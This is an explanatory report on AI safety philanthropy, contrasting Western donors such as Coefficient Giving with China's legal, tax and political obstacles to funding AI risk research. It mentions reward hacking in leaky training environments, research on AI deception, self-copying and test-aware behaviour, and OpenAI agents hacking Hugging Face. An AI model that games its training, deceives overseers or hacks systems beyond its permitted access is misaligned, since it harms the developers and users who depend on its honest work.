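Their plan is also an example of what a group like this can do without a patron. They want to place a team inside Chinese AI companies to find and fix flaws in the simulated environments used to train AI models. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in such an environment and gets a score. The model can learn to exploit a flaw in the environment instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Xiaomi released the environments for one of its MiMo models, and according to CMLKevin and Sun, two thirds of them leaked information through the logs that record changes to a program's code. The two fear that models trained on faulty tasks will pick up dangerous habits.

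A company might well pay for this service, because a model that cheats in training is also a worse product. The group already has contacts at AI companies, whose employees often take its courses. It has more ambitious plans that are closer to the central problems of alignment, but is leaving those for later. It says it is starting with audits because the problem is pressing and the companies are interested. Even so, with a donor's support, it could have begun with whatever it considered most important.

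### "Basically no money"

Nick Corvino wrote in a 5 October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that independent AI safety researchers in China have "basically no money". EconoTimes summarised the argument two weeks later.

Corvino's explanation is mainly about institutions. This work has little philanthropic funding and few established full-time jobs, so it is hard to make a career of it outside a university, company or state laboratory. Nonprofit rules and funding flows both favour existing organisations. A researcher can start a business and sell safety services instead, but then the work depends on what customers will pay for. Corvino also points out that organised charity in China is young. In this account, the modern sector began to expand after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and the Charity Law, an important step in regulating it, dates only from 2016.

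Labenz reported on The Cognitive Revolution that he had heard China's nonprofits mostly provide services for problems that everyone recognises, and that donors there prefer causes that everyone agrees are good. In America, someone with a strange idea needs to convince only one rich person, and Labenz thinks the whole AI safety community there grew out of a few such donors. In China, most AI safety research comes from universities.

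Neither account is based on measurements. EconoTimes notes that the available figures do not show how much money independent groups receive, and Corvino's phrase does not rule out small grants. Labenz spent two weeks in China, spoke to people on condition of anonymity, and often qualified his remarks about nonprofits with "as far as I can tell". Foreigners interested in AI safety tend to meet the same few people in Beijing and Shanghai, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

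More importantly, Corvino was writing about independent researchers, but the claim being tested covers all AI risk research. A billionaire could give 50 million yuan to a professor's laboratory while every independent group in the country stayed broke. This is realistic because most of the work happens at universities. Concordia AI's 2026 report identified 28 key research groups in the field, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. The other eight presumably include companies and state-backed laboratories, which would leave very few independent groups. A Chinese donor who wanted to fund good AI risk research this year would probably go to a university first, and Corvino's essay doesn't rule that out, even if it is entirely right.

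AI risk research in China is growing quickly. Concordia counted about 36 papers on the safety of the most advanced AI in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, including work on whether AI systems can copy themselves and whether they behave differently when they notice they are being tested. A private donor may have supplied a little of the funding for this research.

### How strong is the evidence?

A gift of 10 million yuan or more would often become public. Chinese universities like to publicise donations, as the ceremony in Chengdu shows, and most donors enjoy the credit. Some foundations, such as Renmin University's, also list large donations in their annual reports, where a gift for a centre on AI risk would probably appear. Researchers also normally thank their funders at the end of a paper. At the April 2026 rate, Chinese groups would publish nearly 700 papers in this field in a year, and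 one person could read all the acknowledgements in a few weeks.

Other kinds of support are easier to miss. A donor can ask to remain anonymous, or prefer a vaguer label such as "trustworthy AI". A gift to a general AI institute can fund work on loss of control because the director cares about it. Support in kind is even harder to trace. An AI company could let a professor use its chips for a year, which might be worth millions of yuan, without either of them thinking of it as a donation. Since the claim covers only money given for the stated purpose of preventing catastrophic harm, it could be true even if a Chinese donor was paying for a good deal of AI risk research.

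A rough calculation shows how much the gaps matter. If the initial estimate is a 20 per cent chance that a qualifying gift exists, and such a gift would have become widely known 70 per cent of the time, having heard of none lowers the estimate to about 7 per cent. If only 30 per cent of such gifts would have become known, the estimate falls to about 15 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but the 30 per cent figure seems more realistic because the award lists, He Xiangjian's foundation, the federation's company funds and most foundations' annual reports are still unchecked. There is probably no qualifying gift, but finding one would not be very surprising.

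The most likely counterexamples to this conclusion would be a Chinese donor funding the Tsinghua hub or Concordia AI, or a university centre that has a large private endowment and lists loss of control among its subjects. The thirtieth brief is an easy place to start looking, since it is public and recent.

Even with one exception of that size, China would still have no donor like Open Philanthropy, and the evidence for this is much stronger. A donor that supported dozens of groups for a decade would need staff to choose them, and its grantees would name it when they hired and published. Concordia, which tracks the field closely enough to count its papers each month, would certainly know about such a donor, and so would every researcher looking for a job.

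## How did Western donors build a nonprofit AI safety sector?

A few people with technology fortunes funded the nonprofit AI safety sector, mostly by backing small, unproven groups and then giving more to the ones that did well. The sector began with a handful of private donors in the 2000s, grew quickly after 2015 and is expected to receive about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Chinese technology donors had enough money to do something similar but spent it on other things, as did nearly all rich donors in Japan, South Korea and continental Europe.

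### The first donors

The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of AI that outperforms people at every mental task. In 2005 it began to work on the dangers instead, after its staff realised that such an AI might harm or even wipe out humanity, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. MIRI relied on a small circle of private donors, the largest of whom was the investor Peter Thiel.

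In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. The institute held an open competition and picked 37 projects, most of them at universities. This is regranting, in which a donor gives money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. It let computer scientists who would never have joined a group like MIRI apply for ordinary research grants to work on AI safety. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, Musk's gift was worth 67 million yuan, less than three New Cornerstone grants at the experimental rate.

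Later that year Musk, Thiel and others promised $1 billion to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and now makes ChatGPT. Donors who worried about AI therefore helped create OpenAI, and they now pay people to test its systems and those of other AI companies.

### Open Philanthropy's early grants

Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015. According to Tuna's account, published by Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, its funders Moskovitz and Tuna worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a research team that other donors could also use, rather than hiring staff for their own foundation. This gave them full-time researchers whose job was to look for neglected problems, including ones that sounded odd.

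In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 while publishing its serious doubts about MIRI's research. The same year it gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found CSET, Georgetown's centre for AI policy. Academic standing helped but was not essential, since the recipients ranged from outsiders to a famous professor.

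Few other philanthropists took the subject seriously at the time, and the field was short of talented people and clear ideas about what to do. Open Philanthropy mainly funded training and young research centres and let grantees try different approaches, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Campos and Schiff count $330 million in Open Philanthropy grants to the field by 2023.

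### Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has funded AI safety through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. In each funding round, part-time recommenders assess applications and advise Tallinn where to give. SFF recommended $34 million across 88 grants in 2025, an average of about $390,000. That is far less than Coefficient Giving's typical grant, and SFF gives small groups another place to apply.

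Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made the largest single gift. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge quantity of it unasked. He gave a large part to the Future of Life Institute, which ended up with roughly $665 million. Some of this money now pays for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in AI safety.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. The fund gave more than a hundred people budgets to make grants on their own judgement. That November, FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. People who had planned around that money had to find another source quickly. The administrators of the bankruptcy could also ask grantees to return money they had already received, because it might belong to FTX's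 customers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, decided to return its $1.25 million.

Open Philanthropy invited the stranded grantees to apply to it instead, so the collapse of one donor left the sector more dependent on another. The collapse also damaged effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Bankman-Fried had been its most famous supporter. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes the movement as nearly discredited at the time and still dealing with the consequences.

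### How a student project became an institution

One of the sector's main training programmes, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), began as a side project. In 2019 some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk thought someone should run a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave them $250,000. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff.

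MATS pairs each participant with an experienced researcher, who supervises a project over several months. Participants learn to choose a question, run experiments and write up the results, much as doctoral students do, but in less time. They also don't need a university that teaches AI safety, which mattered because hardly any did. Good projects led to jobs, and some former participants started organisations that applied for grants of their own. One was Apollo Research, whose studies of deception by AI models featured at the Tsinghua launch in July.

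MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. It employs a few dozen full-time staff and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some at the largest AI companies and at government institutes.

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates what MATS achieves, because the programme can choose people who are already able and committed, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. Campos and Schiff explain that donors in this field try to allow for this by asking what would have happened without the grant. If ten other teams are already working on a question, funding an eleventh may change little. But MATS applicants had very little else to join in 2019, so the early grants probably made more difference than a similar grant would today.

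The first grant was also small by the standards of Chinese science funding. At about 1.7 million yuan, it was little more than half the value of an Xplorer Prize. Tencent could easily have afforded a programme like MATS, but neither of its two science programmes was open to people like its founders.

### How grants turn into organisations

Coefficient Giving finds projects in three ways, according to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by one of its staff. Some proposals arrive through open calls, and the grantmaker often reshapes them. Others are renewals, and the grantmaker encourages the best performers to grow quickly. For the rest, it looks for gaps in the field and creates new grantees to fill them.

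Grant renewals have become very large. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start, received a $36 million grant in November 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient announced in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years. Grants like these let an organisation hire people and buy computing power without seeking funding for each project separately.

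Redwood also gives an idea of what the money can buy. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse what had happened. Berger told Semafor that Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Funders have an interest in making this claim, but it is hard to see who else would have paid. Berger argued that governments move too slowly and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

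Creating a grantee takes more work, because the donor has to notice that something is missing, find a founder and promise enough money for that person to leave a good job. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also gave $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to help set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. *Project Tailwind* (2026) is Coefficient's open call for more such founders, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

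Funders decide faster when fewer people have to agree. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. New Cornerstone's fourth round will take at least eight months from opening to results. Slow review by many experts makes sense for choosing among established mathematicians, but a founder deciding whether to leave a job may not be able to wait that long.

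Regranting supports smaller projects that large funders have no time to investigate. SFF has around 40 "speculators", who can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient has handed over its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. A regranting fund can also specialise. Founders Pledge, for example, supported unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, according to its *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*.

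Regranting can go wrong. SFF's 2026 round was the first with a second donor, Moskovitz. The head of the company that runs it admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go through.

All of this requires donors to accept people without the usual qualifications. When the field was new, it had no degree courses and few senior professors, so a donor who insisted on credentials would have had almost nobody to fund. Researchers often published on internet forums such as LessWrong without formal peer review, which probably let through some poor work that a good journal would have rejected. MIRI drew criticism because only a minority of its staff had a background in technical AI research, but much of the vocabulary it helped develop, including "alignment", is now standard.

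### How much money there is now

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its staff say they are increasing funding so quickly mainly because they think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready for it.

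Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a website for funding small projects, lists 13 funders with estimates of what each gives to AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
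| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Five others | about $22 million | about $73 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough because some money is counted twice, when one funder gives to another, and several of the 2026 figures are forecasts. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because it includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's figure would make the 2025 total about $508 million. With either figure, the projected total for 2026 is more than three times the total for 2025.

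Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, made 27 grants in 2025. It has also joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others in backing an alignment research fund of more than £27 million run by the British government's AI Security Institute.

The OpenAI Foundation is potentially much larger. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported in October that the foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. In June the foundation said that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. The programme includes biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of it is AI risk research.

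Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could matter even more. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. That 80 per cent was worth $112 billion at the price set for the company's stock market debut in November, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). This is about 60 times what all 13 funders expect to give in 2026. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, and about half of the staff take part. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

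Much of this money will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. In October Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effects on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and says the company's safety research will stay in-house. The fund may therefore do little for independent research on AI risk.

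Spending the money well could be harder than raising it. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that it will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it. Coefficient already has more good projects than its staff can investigate, and it often hires fewer grantmakers than planned.

### Could Chinese donors afford this?

Until very recently, Tencent alone was giving basic science sums on the same scale as Coefficient Giving, the West's biggest AI safety donor, was giving AI safety. Tencent's ten-year pledge averages 1 billion yuan a year, or about $149 million at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. That equals 89 per cent of Coefficient's spending on AI in 2024, 42 per cent in 2025, and about 15 per cent of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026.

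Tencent's actual spending is probably somewhat below the average. Paying all 139 New Cornerstone investigators and five overlapping years of Xplorer winners in full would cost at most about 850 million yuan ($127 million) a year. That is still more than twice what Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest funder on Manifund's list, gave to AI safety in 2025.

Individual Chinese donors have made gifts of this size too. Lei Jun's gift to Wuhan University was worth $194 million, more than Coefficient's record grant to Resolution. Yu Renrong's personal contributions to the new university in Ningbo total about $396 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI in all of 2025. All Chinese donations to scientific research in 2023 totaled about $2.2 billion at the same rate, roughly four times the 2025 AI safety total on Manifund's list.

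A shortage of money does not explain why no Chinese donor is known to fund AI risk research at scale. The 10 million yuan threshold is only 1 per cent of Tencent's average annual pledge. Matching Coefficient's current spending of $1 billion (6.7 billion yuan) a year would be much harder, since no Chinese science donor is known to give that much. But the Western donors started with much smaller sums. Musk's gift, the first MATS grant and the money for Russell's centre at Berkeley totalled less than $16 million, or about 106 million yuan.

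Lei and Yu are more like Moskovitz and Tuna than Tencent is, because they gave their own money, and each chose to support a university.

### Criticisms of the Western model

The sector depends on very few donors. Coefficient accounts for 72 per cent of the 2025 total on Manifund's list, and most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and is helping to fund Lightcone Commons, a new regranting scheme. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down may find that the next funder also relies on Moskovitz's money. Donors can also change their minds. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because of the researcher's public statements, which it called objectionable.

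Coefficient has tried to reduce this dependence by attracting other donors, who gave more than $200 million through it in 2025 across all its causes. Its share of the field's funding should fall to about 54 per cent in 2026 if Manifund's forecasts are right.

Critics also complain that the donors and their grantees think alike. Campos and Schiff cite a description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", shaped by effective altruism and by the rationalists, an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. People who share the same assumptions about how AI will develop may all overlook the same danger. The White House has attacked effective altruism for its interest in animal welfare and for weighing the value of different people's lives. Scharpf (2026) points out in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective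 philanthropy.

Berger accepts that the label has "a lot of baggage" and points out that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside the movement. Berger thinks philanthropy is the right way to fund causes with a strong moral argument but no market or majority of voters behind them. This is a good defence of funding unusual causes, but it does not answer the worry that too few people decide which causes get funded. A better reply is that people in the field disagree about a great deal. Some want to pause the development of advanced AI, while others work at the companies developing it.

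Ties to those companies are probably the most serious problem. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous race. Moskovitz answers that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Both points are plausible, but the influence did not last long. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and later joined Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded.

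Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, but the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Coefficient still invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it now gives the shares to a charity that distributes mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Under this policy, Coefficient should not gain financially if AI policy work it funds helps a company it has invested in.

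The policy does not end the sector's dependence on AI wealth. As Stan argued, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. If Anthropic's share price fell by half, its staff would have much less to give to the groups that examine its models. Donors might also hesitate to fund research that could hurt a company whose shares they still hold. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Anthropic's executives favour it and will probably give it a good deal of money. The Astralis Foundation avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and still expects to raise around $100 million in 2026.

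Finally, the grants clearly created a profession, with its own training and employers, but nobody can be sure whether, or how much, they have made the world safer. An environmental donor can measure water quality, but AI safety donors cannot count catastrophes that did not happen, so they rely on indirect signs such as influential papers or alumni in important jobs. People who disagree about AI interpret those signs differently, and a sceptical donor in Beijing could reasonably ask for better evidence.

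### Other rich countries

Most rich countries have nothing like this sector. In the United States, only a handful of the country's hundreds of billionaires have paid for most of the work. None of the large funders on Manifund's list comes from Japan or South Korea, though both countries have big technology companies and long traditions of private support for science. Samsung's science foundation funds basic science, new materials and information technology, much as Tencent does. Japan's Inamori Foundation, set up by the founder of the electronics company Kyocera, is best known for the Kyoto Prize, which honours achievements in science, technology and the arts.

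Continental Europe has a few AI safety donors, including Tallinn. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between advanced AI systems. Astralis, which has a sister foundation in Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. Some of that money is for work in Asia, including China. But the largest European science foundations have other priorities. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, concentrates on medicine and the life sciences, and helped pay for an AI supercomputer that researchers use as a tool.

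The European donors also belong to much the same network as the American ones. Macroscopic's founders came from the effective altruism movement, and Tallinn and Moskovitz now fund grants together. Large private fortunes and a strong technology industry are therefore not enough to produce such a donor, and part of the reason China has none may apply to most other countries too. China's lack of one is nevertheless more surprising than Japan's or Switzerland's, because Chinese companies build some of the most advanced AI in the world.

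## Do law and politics keep Chinese donors away?

Law and politics make it difficult for Chinese donors to support independent AI safety groups, which helps explain why there are so few. They explain the absence of donors less well, because a donor could still pay a university to study AI risk. The state supervises charities, gives more tax relief for some gifts than for others, and put technology founders under heavy pressure after 2020, so donors have good reason to choose causes that officials like. But a gift for research on AI risk would be lawful, and it would probably be fairly safe because officials now talk openly about losing control of AI.

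### The Charity Law

China adopted its Charity Law in 2016 and amended it in December 2023. Article 4 originally required charities to act lawfully, voluntarily and honestly, and not to harm national security or the public interest. The amendment added an opening sentence, which reads "Charity work shall be conducted under the leadership of the Communist Party of China" in the National People's Congress' English text, *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The change took effect on 5 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China amends charity law* (2023).

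The new sentence did not create an approval procedure, and the Party already had plenty of influence over charities. Staff of the CECC, a US congressional commission, examined the charters of 27 mainland organisations and found that 24 required loyalty to the Party (*UPR Stakeholders' Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*). All 27 had sent reports to a United Nations review of China's human rights record, so they were probably more loyal than average.

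The amendment turned a common practice into a legal principle. According to an official explanation republished by NPC Observer (2024), the amendment is meant to help charities serve the overall work of the Party and the state. The explanation also links the law to "common prosperity", the Party's programme for reducing inequality. An official who dislikes a grant can now point to Article 4, and a cautious foundation director may drop the grant before anyone objects.

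Other articles probably matter more from day to day. Charities must report every year on their donations, projects and cooperation with foreign organisations and individuals. Governments from the county level up must include charity in their development plans, and under Article 83 their departments give charities "guidance" and information about needs. A foundation without strong views can easily take its priorities from officials, and few county governments are likely to list loss of control over AI as a need.

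None of this excludes AI risk research. The law counts the development of science as charity, along with the prevention of "pollution and other public hazards", which could arguably include a dangerous AI system. A donor can write a purpose into a gift agreement and complain to the authorities or sue if a charity spends the money on something else. But the law bars donors from naming a beneficiary in which they have an interest, so an AI company's founder could not make a charitable gift to that company's own safety team.

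Article 15 is a more serious worry. It bars charities from funding activities that endanger national security or harm the public interest, but defines neither. A project to prove theorems about AI oversight would be safe, but a foundation's lawyer might hesitate over one that tests whether a leading Chinese model can help someone make a biological weapon, especially if the researchers plan to publish the results.

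The law is hardest on people who want to start a new organisation. A charity must register with a civil affairs department, which has 30 days to decide and can extend that by up to 60 days. Under the 2016 law, local officials often avoided registering new groups because they feared punishment if a group later caused trouble. Reformers hoped the amendment to that law would make registration easier, but they mostly lost to people who wanted tighter control. ICNL's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2025) describes an official view of civil society as a potential threat to the Party's control.

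An American donor who finds a promising researcher can help that person set up a nonprofit within months, but a Chinese donor would first need an official willing to take responsibility for the new group.

### What a gift to basic research costs

In 2022 the finance ministry and the tax administration made it much cheaper for companies to fund basic research. Under Announcement 32 of that year, a company can deduct twice the amount it provides from its taxable profit.

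A company that gives 100 million yuan to a public university for basic research can deduct 200 million yuan from its taxable profit. At the standard corporate tax rate of 25 per cent, this saves it 50 million yuan in tax, so the gift costs it 50 million. For an ordinary gift to a charity, the company can deduct only the amount given, normally up to 12 per cent of the year's profit. Gifts to groups outside the tax-deduction system are not deductible.

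| Use of 100 million yuan | Amount deducted | Tax saved at 25% | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research at a university | 200 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Ordinary gift to a qualifying charity | 100 million | 25 million | 75 million |
| Gift to a group that does not qualify | none | none | 100 million |
| The company's own research | 200 million | 50 million | 50 million |

Many technology companies pay a reduced tax rate of 15 per cent, so the university gift costs them 70 million yuan and the ordinary gift costs them 85 million.

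The last row of the table comes from notes for a Chinese accounting course, which list the same extra deduction for most companies' in-house research. A technology company therefore saves no more tax by funding a professor than by hiring its own researchers, and it can keep what its own researchers discover. Retailers and property companies have a stronger incentive to fund outside research. According to the tax administration's guide to the announcement, they can claim the deduction for funding basic research elsewhere but not for doing their own research.

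Much alignment research would probably qualify. The announcement covers work with no particular application in mind and "goal-oriented" basic research, which lays the groundwork for solving problems that people know about now or may discover later. A study of why AI models learn to deceive their overseers fits the goal-oriented category well. Failed experiments also count. But the rules exclude social science, the humanities and research done abroad, so a centre for AI policy would not qualify, and presumably a training programme like MATS or a shared office for safety researchers would not either.

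The recipient also has to qualify, as public universities and state research institutes do. A private nonprofit institute qualifies only if it registers with the civil affairs authorities, lists scientific research or technical services as its business, and obtains tax-exempt status. An independent group could meet all three conditions, but one registered as an ordinary company, as many social enterprises are, would fail the first. Supporting such a group would cost a company up to twice as much after tax as funding the same research at a university.

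The company decides for itself whether it qualifies for the deduction and claims it on its tax return without needing permission, keeping the contract and receipts in case of an inspection. The contract has to state that the money is for basic research, but nobody checks whether the subject is a national priority. A gift of 10 million yuan for alignment research at a university, which would meet the threshold for funding at scale, could cost a profitable company as little as 5 million after the deduction.

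Tax law therefore encourages companies to fund universities but does little to discourage them from funding AI risk research. Personal donors benefit less because they cannot claim the extra deduction.

### Pressure on technology founders

In October 2020 Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, which Ma controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market debut ever. The authorities halted the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. The following April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its power over merchants.

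The campaign soon spread to other companies. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director on the US National Security Council, calls it a "complete 360-degree crackdown" on financial, social and political risks.

In August 2021 Xi Jinping chaired a Party meeting on common prosperity that encouraged rich people and companies to give more back to society. The next day Tencent promised the campaign 50 billion yuan, on top of the 50 billion it had promised for social projects in April. Two weeks later Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan by 2025. Tencent's plans included basic science, education, rural development and cutting carbon emissions. Alibaba's included help for small businesses, better insurance for delivery workers and a 20 billion yuan fund for its home province, Zhejiang.

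The state had endorsed all of these causes, and the timing makes it hard to believe the companies chose freely. Together the pledges came to 200 billion yuan, 20,000 times the 10 million yuan threshold, and neither company announced anything for AI risk research. Not all of the money was charity, since helping farmers and small shops sell online also brings Alibaba more business.

Ma's speech probably taught founders that criticising regulators in public is dangerous. Funding research on AI catastrophes could come close to such criticism, because it might suggest that regulators have missed something. It also draws attention to the dangers of an industry that the government is eager to grow. Gewirtz thinks AI companies have yet to face their own version of the crackdown, but expects that they will. A founder who agrees might prefer to keep quiet and fund something less controversial, such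 as a school.

But fear of a crackdown could also lead donors to fund AI risk research. If regulators say they want AI to stay under human control, paying for research on how to control it is a good way to please them. Founders who gave to rural development in 2021 did so for much the same reason.

### Do donors simply follow the state?

The best evidence that law and politics keep Chinese donors away from AI risk research is their move into poverty relief after Xi called for it in 2017. But Xi also named pollution as one of the country's main battles in the same period, and the largest donors still gave very little to environmental causes. State approval was therefore not enough to make a cause popular with donors. Poverty relief was already familiar to them and produced visible results within a year or two, which may have mattered as much as Xi's call.

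Political pressure only partly explains private funding for science. The state encourages private money for basic research, and an official federation supervises New Cornerstone, which Tencent set up in 2022, when the crackdown was still recent. But the Future Science Prize dates from 2016 and the Xplorer Prize from 2018, both before Ant's listing was halted. The crackdown therefore did not create Chinese entrepreneurs' interest in science, though it probably made Tencent give more, and sooner.

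Japan and South Korea have no large AI safety donors either, though neither has a ruling party that supervises charity as China's does. This also counts against a purely political explanation. If China repealed the Charity Law, it would most likely still lack such donors for some years.

There is no publicly known case of an official stopping a Chinese gift for AI risk research. This is only modest evidence that officials don't block such gifts, since an official would object in private and a donor who expects a refusal may never ask. But a policy of blocking them would probably have left some trace by now, such as a cancelled centre or a complaint from a professor.

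### Foreign money and the police

The Overseas NGO Law, which took effect in 2017, is the main obstacle to Western donors, who have plenty of money and want the work done, and might fund it if Chinese donors will not. The law covers foreign foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits, and makes the Ministry of Public Security and provincial police responsible for registering them. A foreign nonprofit that wants to work in mainland China, or pay someone else to work there, must open a registered office or file a "temporary activity" with a Chinese partner.

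Suppose a California foundation wants to give Tsinghua's AI safety hub $500,000 for visiting researchers. To open an office, it needs a sponsor from an official list, usually a government department or a body close to one. It then applies to the police, who have 60 days to decide. Once registered, it must send its sponsor an annual plan of its projects and spending, publish a yearly report and have its accounts audited in China.

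Finding a sponsor is often the hardest step. The law leaves sponsors' duties vague, and many worry they will be liable for what a foreign group does, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026). The law firm counted 728 registered offices of foreign groups in March 2026. Of the offices opened in recent years, 62 opened in 2025, the most in five years but very few for a country of China's size.

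For a single grant, the foundation would do better to file a temporary activity. ICNL's *China's Overseas NGO Law* explains that this can consist of funding alone. Tsinghua is a public institution, so it can act as the Chinese partner. It has to obtain any approvals it needs and send the police the agreement, the budget and the source of the money at least 15 days before the work begins. The $500,000 must go through Tsinghua's bank account and be accounted for separately. The activity can last a year at most, and both sides must report on it within 30 days of its end. ChinaFile found that by January 2019 a fair number of foreign groups had kept longer programmes going by filing again each year.

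An independent group is much harder to fund. Only state bodies, people's organisations, public institutions and social organisations can be partners, which excludes groups registered as companies. The law also bars foreign nonprofits from financing profit-making or political activities, which could rule out a small safety company that sells audits or one that campaigns for new AI laws.

Both the foreign nonprofit and the Chinese recipient can be punished. If the nonprofit is unregistered and has not filed the activity, Chinese people who knowingly accept its money can be given a warning, have the money confiscated and, in serious cases, be detained for up to ten days. A young researcher in Beijing would be taking a real risk by accepting the kind of informal grant that Western funders make in a few days.

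Foreign schools, scientific institutes and academic organisations can cooperate with their Chinese counterparts without registering or filing, according to ChinaFile, although other state rules still apply. A Western donor could therefore pay for the Western side of a joint project, such as one between Berkeley and Tsinghua.

Shanghai has also begun to welcome foreign groups that work on technology. Since January 2026 the authorities in its Lin-gang district have been able to act as their sponsor, and they cover half the cost of some events, up to 2 million yuan. A foreign AI safety organisation could try to use this arrangement, although it wasn't designed for AI safety.

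### What Western funders do about China

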